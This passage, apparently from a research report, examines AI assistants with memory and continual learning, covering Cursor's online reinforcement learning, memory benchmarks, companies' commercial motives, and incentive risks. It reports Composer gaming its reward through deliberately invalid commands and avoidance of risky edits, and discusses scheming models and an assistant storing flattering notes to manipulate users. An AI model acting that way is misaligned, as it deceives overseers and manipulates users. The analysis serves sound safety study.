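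Developers could avoid most of this expense by having all users share one model that learns from everybody, but then a group of users could teach it to give racist replies to everyone else. A developer who trains a shared model on live reactions therefore needs a way to check each update before releasing it.

### Cursor's models

Cursor does this with large batches of data, and it tests each new version of its agent before release. It first tried the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor released the retrained version on 12 September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

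The training signal is whether the user accepts a suggestion. In the developers' simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion in the second case. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

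The calculation behind each update is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release a new version, collect reactions to it and train again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer to ignore.

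In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the weights, and updates them.
3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, in case the update has damaged other abilities.
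4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Composer's weights can change several times a day. In a comparison on live users, the retrained Composer 1.5 made modest gains. Its code was 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the project, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent.

Composer also learned two bad habits from live training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting these commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed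 the reward for edits. The editing rate would otherwise have fallen sharply.

Composer improves from experience after release through changes to its weights, but it learns from its users as a group. If a programmer tells it on Monday that her team writes dates with the day first, this training gives her no reason to expect it to use that format on Tuesday. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or kinds of work.

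GitHub uses a slower process for a similar feature in its own programming assistant. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each on a fixed set of cases, then with engineers at GitHub and Microsoft. It releases only the most promising to a small share of users.

### How much do stored notes help?

An assistant that stores notes isn't necessarily learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets three conditions for learning. The improvement has to last over time and through unrelated work, the agent has to revise what it knows when the facts change, and the experience has to help with new tasks as well as repeated ones.

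*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with series of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, poker and disease-outbreak forecasting. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may make up to 15 trial queries per question, and its reward is the share of these it leaves unused. The column for verified purchases is labelled "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these oddities needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, so some of what the agent remembers becomes wrong.

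The researchers run every system in two ways, once with its history and once with a reset before each problem. They then calculate

normalised gain = (reward with history − reward with resets) / (maximum reward − reward with resets)

Suppose an agent saves 40 per cent of its queries when it is reset and 55 per cent when it keeps its history, and the maximum is 100 per cent. Its gain is 25 per cent, because it improved by 15 of a possible 60 percentage points. This measure prevents a model from scoring well merely because it was good at the task from the start.

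The table shows seven of the twelve systems. "Full history" means the software keeps the whole record of earlier problems in the context window. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 and ACE are dedicated memory systems.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% (± 3.6) | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% (± 5.7) | $38.60 |
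| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% (± 5.9) | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% (± 9.1) | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% (± 3.4) | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% (± 2.5) | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% (± 3.0) | $14.30 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. It made clear gains in sales forecasting and in mapping radio channels, but hardly any in poker, software engineering or the studies of patient survival. Agents often stuck with early mistakes after feedback had revealed them.

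Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for ACE and the notepads but not for Mem0, which matched full history when both used the same model. Mem0 is slightly ahead in that comparison on the leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. The test also favours full history because its series run from 12 to 120 problems, whereas a person's chats over several years could easily outgrow any context window. The results are ageing, since in late November 2026 the leaderboard still showed the same twelve systems, the newest built on Claude Opus 4.7 from April.

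The choice of problems strongly affects the result. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of series in programming, research and language tasks. In a controlled series, a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an early task is guaranteed to be useful later, while in a naive series it may not be. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge on controlled series, but barely differed on naive ones. On naive series and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. Ordinary use of an assistant is probably more like a naive series than a controlled one.

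Notes can interfere with each other much as weights do. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent did several kinds of code repair and stored useful instructions as it went. When it could use only instructions from the same kind of task, its average score was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory it never updated. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than one that was never updated. Separating the instructions by task fixed this without any retraining, which is an advantage of notes over weights.

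Experience makes newer models faster more than it improves their final results. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, and another started afresh each time. After a quarter of the time, the copies with a history led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with a history than without one. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with its history. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the figures for individual agents are less reliable than the overall pattern.

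*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to office work, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one to open the next. All 17 combinations of model and software kept their notes from task to task but had frozen weights. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels when it could revise a failed attempt once after feedback, and completed all five levels in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. That score mixes learning with general ability because it doesn't subtract what the same agent would have achieved after resets. The design of Asawa and colleagues is therefore the better guide to how much experience adds.

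### What developers have promised

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now heads Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on Patel's podcast some months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic. He said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

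In February 2026, Amodei told Patel in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei* that there was "a good chance that in the next year or two, we also solve" continual learning. But he thought it might prove unnecessary, because "you get most of the way there without it". He argued that training already gives a model broader knowledge than any employee has, and that the model can pick up the rest from its context window. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens.

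Patel's counterexample was his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei replied that a capable model could study the earlier interviews and edits, read the public's reactions and question the staff. He added that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel thought programming was a special case because the code is a written record of the work. Their disagreement is about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge exists in a form that a model can read. An editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long may not exist in that form, unlike the accountant's year-end work.

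*EdgeBench* (2026) gives some support to Amodei's view. In this test by the Chinese company ByteDance, agents work on one task for at least 12 hours. Among models released since September 2025, the speed at which agents improved during a run doubled about every three months. Agents that continued from their own experience also did better than agents that restarted. But all of this learning took place within a single run, and none of it changed the models' weights.

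Amodei's deadline falls between February 2027 and February 2028. One of the methods he mentioned was a longer context window, so Anthropic could say it had solved the problem without building a model that changes through use. Douglas's year is almost over, and the evidence so far is against him. The strongest system in October's *Continual Learning Exam* still worked from notes and failed more than half the levels. But he said "satisfying", which is vague enough that fast-improving agents with good notes might count.

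Google has published designs in which some weights change during use. Titans, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one. The small network updates its own weights when it receives input it predicted badly. Nested Learning, from November 2025, divides a model into parts that change at different speeds. The fast parts adjust to new information at once, while the slow ones stay stable to preserve older skills. HOPE, a model built on this principle, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, and the researchers wrote that the approach "offers a robust foundation for closing the gap" with human learning.

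That statement describes a research direction. HOPE has at most 1.3 billion weights, against an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether the work was enough for continual learning, its lead author, Ali Behrouz, said it might be, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He also pointed out that people still have to prepare the training data, and that Google's benchmarks didn't test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real settings.

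Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed because he thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The founders aim to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, but they have no product yet.

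DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have similar ambitions. A transcript attributed to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes continual learning as a major unsolved problem and a step towards artificial general intelligence. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that the transcript comes from an investors' meeting on 20 May 2026. An institution involved in the investment confirmed the meeting and found the contents credible, but DeepSeek had not confirmed the transcript by late October. Software produced the text automatically, and the English version doesn't identify the speakers.

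## Why did companies want assistants that remember?

OpenAI, Google and their rivals could add memory to their existing models by storing notes, without waiting for continual learning. Their public reasons for doing so mostly concern the product. An assistant that remembers saves users from repeating themselves and gives them a reason to come back. It also makes switching to a rival less attractive, because users would have to start again, and it gives the company a profile of the user that can help it choose advertisements.

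There is strong evidence that companies wanted assistants to be more convenient and to become a lasting part of users' lives. Memory also makes it harder to switch to a rival, although users can now copy much of their profile to one in minutes. Advertising is a weaker explanation, at least for OpenAI, because ChatGPT had memory for two years before it showed ads. Assistants originally forgot past conversations because their weights were fixed and each new conversation started with an empty context window, and product teams had no commercial reason to preserve this limitation.

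### Complaints about repetition

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, it promised that memory "saves you from having to repeat information". OpenAI makes almost the same promise on its current help page.

Users had complained about having to repeat themselves. The host of the Limitless Podcast told OpenAI's two heads of memory that seconds before he learned of ChatGPT's memory feature, he had been ranting to a friend that ChatGPT didn't know who he was whenever he opened a new chat. Gaertner quotes a 2025 newsletter for women in midlife who are "tired of re-explaining your life to ChatGPT". It suggests telling the assistant once about details such as having two children and a creative business. At Google, Woodward called the option to connect Gmail and Photos to Gemini a top user request.

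These are anecdotes and company statements, and a count of complaints would be better evidence. But the annoyance is easy to understand, since someone who opens five new chats a day and spends half a minute explaining background in each loses about 15 hours a year.

Convenience explains saved notes better than it explains a profile drawn from every chat. Custom instructions already let people write down facts that rarely change, such as a job or a diet. OpenAI justifies the profile by saying that users don't flag everything that will matter later and that old notes go out of date. That is a fair argument about convenience, but by 2025 OpenAI was also describing a larger ambition.

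### A lifelong assistant as the aim

On 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past chats, OpenAI added a line to its announcement: "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." A product like that gives users more reason to stay the longer they use it.

Sam Altman posted the same day that the upgrade pointed towards "ai systems that get to know you over your life". Gaertner traces how quickly the industry's sales language changed. In early 2024, OpenAI spoke of remembering information. By April 2025, the head of Microsoft AI was writing that Copilot remembers "who you are", and Meta was marketing its app as "built to get to know you".

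A month later, in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), a podcast recorded at the investment firm's conference, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to be people's "core AI subscription". Asked about customisation, he described his ideal as a very small reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context. The context would hold every conversation, book and email of a person's life, and would keep growing without the model ever being retrained.

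A trillion tokens is a million times the size of Claude's current context window. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,700 years to read that much, so the text of one life would fill only a small part of it. Altman said OpenAI could not build this yet. His ideal does not involve continual learning in the strict sense.

An internal OpenAI paper from before these statements sets out much the same aim. OpenAI planned to start turning ChatGPT into a super-assistant in the first half of 2025, "one that knows you, understands what you care about" and helps with a very wide range of tasks. The paper became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Business Today's *OpenAI eyes future where ChatGPT becomes your 'AI Super Assistant'* (2025) gives its title as "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy". Futurism dates it to the end of 2024 and describes it as heavily redacted.

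The paper is stronger evidence than any launch post because OpenAI wrote it for its own use, not to win customers. It shows that knowing the user was part of the product plan before the April 2025 upgrade. Because of the redactions, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected to gain. In testimony on 22 April 2025, Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, described the super-assistant as aspirational for now, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025).

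OpenAI has continued to pursue this aim. In December 2025 Altman spoke of "infinite, perfect memory" in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He contrasted it with a human assistant, who can't remember every word you have ever said or read every document you have written. In 2026 another OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, described the goal as a personal agent that helps "across everything in your life", according to Digital Trends.

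Anthropic has described a narrower goal than recording a user's whole life. In Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025), Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, talks about Claude understanding a user's "complete work context". The company still says that Claude's memory is meant to focus on work.

### Does memory keep people coming back?

Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a given time. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users in May 2025, so a change of even one percentage point in retention would have affected more than five million people.

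Altman expects memory to help OpenAI keep users because he believes people will get to know an AI system, invest in it and then stay (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Seven Big Thoughts on OpenAI's Strategy & Future*). He said of businesses connecting their data to OpenAI's systems, "I expect that'll be pretty sticky too."

Anthropic's decision to give free users memory is the clearest case of a launch tied to keeping customers. Anthropic made the change on 2 March 2026, after a few days of what it called "unprecedented demand". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) describes it as an attempt to keep these new users. ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan, so people who had switched to Claude had a reason to go back if Claude didn't remember their past conversations.

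Paying customers often got memory features first, which also fits the companies' interest in selling subscriptions. OpenAI gave its 2025 and 2026 upgrades to paying users first, and in 2025 it kept the fuller version for them. Google and Anthropic also started with paying customers. Computing costs may explain part of this.

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how memory affects user retention. In its June 2026 post, OpenAI calls memory a critical part of the ChatGPT experience, but none of the tests it describes measures whether people came back.

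People who use ChatGPT every day have more for it to remember and are also more likely to still be using it next month, with or without memory, so comparing users who have many memories with users who have few would be misleading. To measure whether memory keeps users, a company would have to withhold it from a random group of new users and count how many in each group remained after, say, six months. OpenAI releases features in stages and probably has figures of this kind. Until a company publishes some, the claim that memory keeps users rests on executives' expectations and common sense.

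### What it costs to leave

People may stay with an assistant because it serves them well or because leaving is hard. Economists call the second reason lock-in. Memory can create both reasons, and the way to distinguish them is to ask whether users would still stay if they could take their stored context to another assistant.

An invented example shows how the cost works. A woman pays $20 a month for an assistant that has stored two years of her projects and preferences. That context is worth $6 a month to her. A rival that lacks it must be $6 a month better or cheaper before she gains by moving. If an import tool carries over 70 per cent of the value, she loses only the other 30 per cent:

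$6 × (1 − 0.70) = $1.80 a month

The gap also closes with use, because the new assistant builds its own memory. Suppose the assistant regains $1 of monthly value each month.

| | Without import | With import |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | $6.00 a month | $1.80 a month |
| Time until the new assistant catches up | 6 months | Under 2 months |
| Total loss in that time | About $18 | About $1.60 |

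On these figures, the tool removes 70 per cent of the monthly gap but about 90 per cent of the total loss. It would help less if the missing 30 per cent were the details that take longest to rebuild, such as how she likes a difficult client handled.

Industry observers have mostly assumed that switching assistants really is hard. Kantrowitz concludes that leaving ChatGPT could become extremely difficult if Altman's plan works, though Altman did not say this. Android Authority writes that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep its memory and their chat history. The Limitless host called memory the most valuable "moat" in AI, meaning a lasting barrier against competitors.

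OpenAI's wider plans could make it harder to leave ChatGPT. Altman told the conference in May 2025 that people would want to use an assistant that knows them in many different places, and he hoped they would be able to sign in to other companies' services with OpenAI. He repeated the idea in autumn 2025 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, saying that most people will want one AI service across their whole life. If a travel site and a tax program both relied on OpenAI's profile of a user, someone who left ChatGPT would have to start again with those too.

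Google's advantage comes from data it held before Gemini existed. Woodward, making a point about privacy, says users' emails and photos are already at Google, so they don't need to send sensitive data elsewhere to personalise the assistant. He calls this "a key differentiator", and Fortune judged that other companies may find the advantage hard to match.

Users can also let other assistants read their Google data, which reduces Google's advantage. ChatGPT can connect to Gmail, and Fortune notes that Microsoft's Copilot can connect to Gmail and Google Drive. Google's assistant is still simpler to set up, and its users don't have to trust a second company with their mail.

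### Copying a memory to a rival

ChatGPT's rivals evidently believe that stored memories discourage people from switching assistants, since they have built tools to transfer them. Anthropic offered a way to import memories when it brought memory to individual subscribers in October 2025. Axios at the time compared the difficulty of getting data out of a chatbot to that of getting it out of Facebook. Anthropic promoted a simpler version of its import tool in March 2026, and Google followed on 26 March.

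Anthropic's tool is mostly a piece of text, as Willison (2026) pointed out. The user goes through three steps:

1. She copies a prompt written by Anthropic and pastes it into her old assistant. It asks for every stored memory, in her own words where possible, and for anything else the assistant has learned about her.
2. The old assistant writes out a list.
3. She pastes the list into Claude's settings, and Claude turns it into separate entries that she can review.

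Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says that customers can move their memories to Claude in under a minute, and that the months they spent teaching another AI shouldn't go to waste. Users can transfer memories from ChatGPT this way because OpenAI and Anthropic both store them as ordinary text. If ChatGPT had learned about a user through changes to its weights, the user could not have pasted the result into Claude.

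The copy may be incomplete. The old assistant can list only what its software puts into the context window, which may be less than the company has stored. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. A user who had told ChatGPT about her mother's illness might have to tell Claude again. Leaving such details behind benefits some users, and Anthropic suggests editing the prompt to exclude anything sensitive.

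Google's tools carry over more. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, concedes that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Gemini accepts a file of a user's whole chat history as well as a pasted summary, so users can search their old conversations and continue them there. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* shows where to request that file in ChatGPT and in Claude. It warns that the process may take up to a day, so users in a hurry may prefer the summary.

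The largest assistants let users export their chats, and Claude's users can also ask it to write out its memories word for word. A company that relied only on lock-in would be unlikely to make exporting data this easy. But each company does more to help people switch to its assistant than to help them leave. The Gemini tool has no direct link to other assistants, so users still have to move the data themselves.

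In the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation also gives people the right to obtain personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Guidance from European regulators excludes data that a company has inferred. On that reading, the right covers the chats in which someone discussed her trip to Singapore, but probably not the description of her that a background process wrote from them. She may still be able to get that description by pasting a prompt.

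The Gemini import tools were at first unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. They became available in Britain on 29 April 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

People's behaviour also suggests that memory does not simply lock users in. Many of those who rushed to Claude in March 2026 presumably had a history with ChatGPT. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions two reasons for leaving, a preference for Claude's coding abilities and anger at OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense. Neither reason concerns memory, and people with such reasons may not much mind spending a few weeks explaining themselves again.

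People can also use several assistants at once. An office worker may use Copilot because her employer pays for it, Gemini because it came with her phone, and ChatGPT at home. Importing memories into one assistant doesn't delete them from another, so she can give all three the same description of herself. Altman is betting that most people will eventually prefer a single service. If he is wrong, each company will have only part of a user's profile, and none will have much to keep that user from leaving.

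### Advertising based on chats

Meta has the most direct commercial use for what people tell an assistant, because it now uses their chats with its AI to help choose the posts and ads they see. It treats an interest someone mentions in a chat like one they show by liking a page (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month when Meta announced the change in October 2025. Meta offers users tools to adjust the ads they see, but its announcement mentions no setting that entirely excludes AI chats from the selection.

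Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money through ads or subscriptions, as Fortune (2025) reported. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. A man who asks Meta AI what to buy his sister for her birthday may therefore add to Meta's data about her.

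Meta could log every chat for its advertising system without giving the assistant access to past chats. Advertising therefore better explains why a company keeps transcripts than why it gives them to the model. Memory may still help advertising indirectly, if people disclose more to an assistant that remembers past chats.

The dates also suggest that advertising was not OpenAI's original motive for adding memory. Memory arrived in February 2024, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first ads on 9 February 2026, for adults in the United States on the free and Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, yet they were the first to get each of the larger memory upgrades. Before the test began, however, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was considering using memory as a basis for personalised ads.

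OpenAI now uses memory to help choose ads. In the US test, it matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. If ChatGPT remembered that she was vegetarian, it could in principle choose a vegetarian kit, even if she hadn't mentioned her diet that day.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page, sets out the limits on this:

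- Advertisers never see chats or memories, only totals such as the number of clicks.
- A separate switch keeps past chats and memory out of the choice of ads. With it off, the ads depend more on the current chat.
- No ads appear in temporary chats or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.
- Clicking on an ad or hiding it adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory.
- Free users can turn ads off altogether in return for fewer messages and fewer features.

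OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version of the ads that does not use memory until the user accepts an invitation to personalise.

By August 2026 OpenAI had also launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The company therefore has a reason it didn't have in 2024 to remember its free users well. It says the ads run on systems separate from the chat model and don't influence the model's answers. It also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

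## Does removing resets change what an assistant is rewarded for?

A company that wants its users to return could train an assistant to bring them back, or it could add memory and keep training the model one reply at a time. The difference matters for safety, even though users might not be able to tell the two products apart. Memory lets a released assistant affect later sessions, but the assistant is rewarded for doing so only if training gives it credit for what happens in those sessions.

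### Why short episodes are reassuring

The safety argument depends on what Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls the incentivized episode, the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Suppose a model seeks only reward within an episode shorter than six months, and no AI system could seize control of the reward process until at least six months had passed. The model would have no incentive to work towards seizing control. It would even have an incentive to tell people about other systems that were planning to do so, if telling them earned it more reward before the episode ended.

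This reassurance doesn't hold if the model has goals that extend past the episode. Carlsmith's worst case is a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training so that it, or some other AI system, can gain power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training and what earns reward, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that scoring well now serves those later aims. Memory contributes mainly to the first of these. Carlsmith expects developers to give personal assistants a good deal of information about the time, the user and the effects of their actions, because assistants work better with it. Stored notes are one way to provide that information, but they don't by themselves make a model care about what happens after the episode.

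Longer episodes weaken the argument even for a model that optimizes only for reward, because more plans can produce reward before the episode ends. A developer can also lengthen an episode without meaning to. If a company scores a chat by whether the user comes back within a week, the episode lasts a week, however short the conversation was.

### Two replies, two sessions

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check her business plan. Reply A goes through the weak points and scores 10, and the reply to her new draft the following week also scores 10. Reply B is a little worse and scores 9, but the assistant also stores a note that she likes encouragement and finds long objections tiring. The note makes her easier to please, and the following week's reply scores 12.

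| What training counts | Reply A | Reply B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| This session only | 10 | 9 | A |
| Both sessions, the next at 40% | 14 | 13.8 | A |
| Both sessions, the next at 60% | 16 | 16.2 | B |
| Both sessions in full | 20 | 21 | B |

If g is the weight on the next session, B wins when

9 + 12g > 10 + 10g

which is true when g exceeds 0.5. A note that lasts needs less weight than that. If it adds two points to every later session until somebody deletes it, and each session counts g times as much as the one before, its total value is 2g + 2g² + 2g³ and so on, or 2g/(1 − g). This is more than the one point that B loses today as soon as g exceeds one third.

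B is the better reply only if the assistant has memory and gets credit for both sessions. If it has memory but gets credit for only one session, A still wins by 10 to 9. If it gets credit for both sessions but has no memory, the note never reaches the next session, so nothing makes up for the point B loses.

A developer might have good reasons to reward a model for scores in later sessions. A note about a user's peanut allergy raises next week's score, and without credit for such notes, a model has little incentive to write them well. But the developer can't tell from a two-point rise whether the assistant served the user better or made her less demanding, because both raise the score by the same amount.

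### What each of the four changes adds

All four changes to assistants since 2024 give them new ways to affect what comes later. Whether these changes alter what an assistant is rewarded for depends on how the developer trains the model.

| Change | New means | What would reward using them |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note or profile reaches later sessions | Scoring the reply that wrote the note by how later sessions go |
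| Acting without a message | The assistant can start a session and draw the user back | Scoring an unprompted message by whether the user returns |
| Long runs | Early steps shape the files and tests that later steps rely on | One score for the whole run |
| Weights that change through use | Today's behaviour becomes training data for tomorrow's model | Scoring today's behaviour by how well the updated model does |

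Developers seem to have moved the episode boundary furthest for long runs. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max across several context windows. Cursor trains in five-hour cycles, which makes it hard to reward effects that take days to appear, and OpenAI judges single replies in its published tests of ChatGPT's memory. None of these accounts describes a consumer assistant being rewarded for a user's later chats, but they don't rule it out, because developers seldom publish their reward signals in detail.

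Training on long runs could affect behaviour between sessions even if the developer never rewards the model for what happens in a later session. If the whole run gets one score, training rewards an agent for writing compaction summaries that help the later work score better. After release, the same model writes memory notes for later sessions. Summaries and notes both reach the model as text at the start of a context window, so a habit learned within runs could easily carry over. *Scheming AIs* raises a related doubt about whether models will think in calendar time. A model might measure time in tokens, and no tokens are added while a user waits a month to reply.

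### Learners that change their own future

Setting a short horizon doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms whose behaviour changes the inputs they receive later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like or by making them more predictable. They call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learning method would learn to act on it with enough training. In the business-plan example, memory makes the incentive to write the flattering note present, and giving the assistant credit for the next session reveals it.

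Their main test has the same structure as that example. A learner repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one. If we double their rewards and add 11, we get the numbers for replies A (defect) and B (cooperate):

| | Reply A now | Reply B now |
|---|---|---|
| Last session: reply A | 10 | 9 |
| Last session: reply B | 12 | 11 |

Reply A always scores one point more than reply B in the current session. But a learner that always gives B scores 11 points per session, while one that always gives A scores 10.

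Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that later rewards did not count. They first tested a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely if it earned more reward. These learners almost never learned to cooperate. The result is reassuring for assistants, because developers mostly train language models with methods from this family. Carlsmith discusses a similar case, in which an agent can take 1 point today or give the next day's agent 10. He expects an agent trained with ordinary policy gradients to take the 1 point, though he calls his understanding hazy and wants experiments to check it.

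Adding population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, changed the result. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that cooperated in the previous round starts the next one in the better row of the table, so it can look like a strong performer and get copied. Cooperation became more common with more frequent selection and with larger populations.

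Q-learning, a method that keeps a running average of the reward for each action, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how this can happen. If the previous choice were equally often A and B, A would average 11 and B would average 10. But a learner tends to repeat itself. If its previous choice matches its current one with probability q, the averages are

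A: 10q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 2q

B: 11q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 2q

and B looks better once q exceeds 0.75. The learner never receives credit for a later session. It simply meets B mostly in sessions that an earlier B had already made easy.

The same could happen to an assistant if its training sessions begin with notes it wrote itself. A developer who judged replies by their average score over all sessions might then accidentally reward the flattering note. Comparing several replies to the same user with the same stored notes avoids this mistake, because A scores one point higher in both rows.

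Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their own earlier choices. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached up to 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step. Context swapping didn't work well in their simulation of a news site. There, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but also shifted readers' interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate.

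These were very small systems. A single adjustable number controlled each policy-gradient learner in the dilemma, and the news simulation assumed that showing an article increases interest in its subject. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often a large language model would learn to write self-serving notes, but they do show that a discount factor of 0 is not enough to prevent it.

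### Choosing between versions

Companies also choose between finished models, and this choice can reward results in later sessions even when training does not. Carlsmith calls this extra layer of selection an outer loop. In his example, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the developer keeps the one that does best in the last game. If agents can sacrifice early games to do better in the last, this selection favours those that do.

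Suppose a company that trains many candidate models, as GitHub does, chose among 32 versions of a chatbot by how many users were still active a month later. A version that wrote flattering notes might be chosen, even though nobody had rewarded the notes. The pressure would be weak, because choosing one version out of 32 supplies at most five bits of information, whereas reinforcement learning scores very many separate replies. Carlsmith also expects outer loops like this one to influence models much less strongly than training does, depending on the details. Still, a company that wants to rely on short episodes should check what it measures when choosing which model to release.

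### Do models come to pursue reward?

Training only makes rewarded behaviour more common. A model can score well without any notion of reward, although the argument so far has treated models as if they wanted it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models behave differently depending on what they believe the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores their work.

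The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One set described a grader that rewards a certain feature, such as a style of writing loops in code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The other set reversed the preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the feature:

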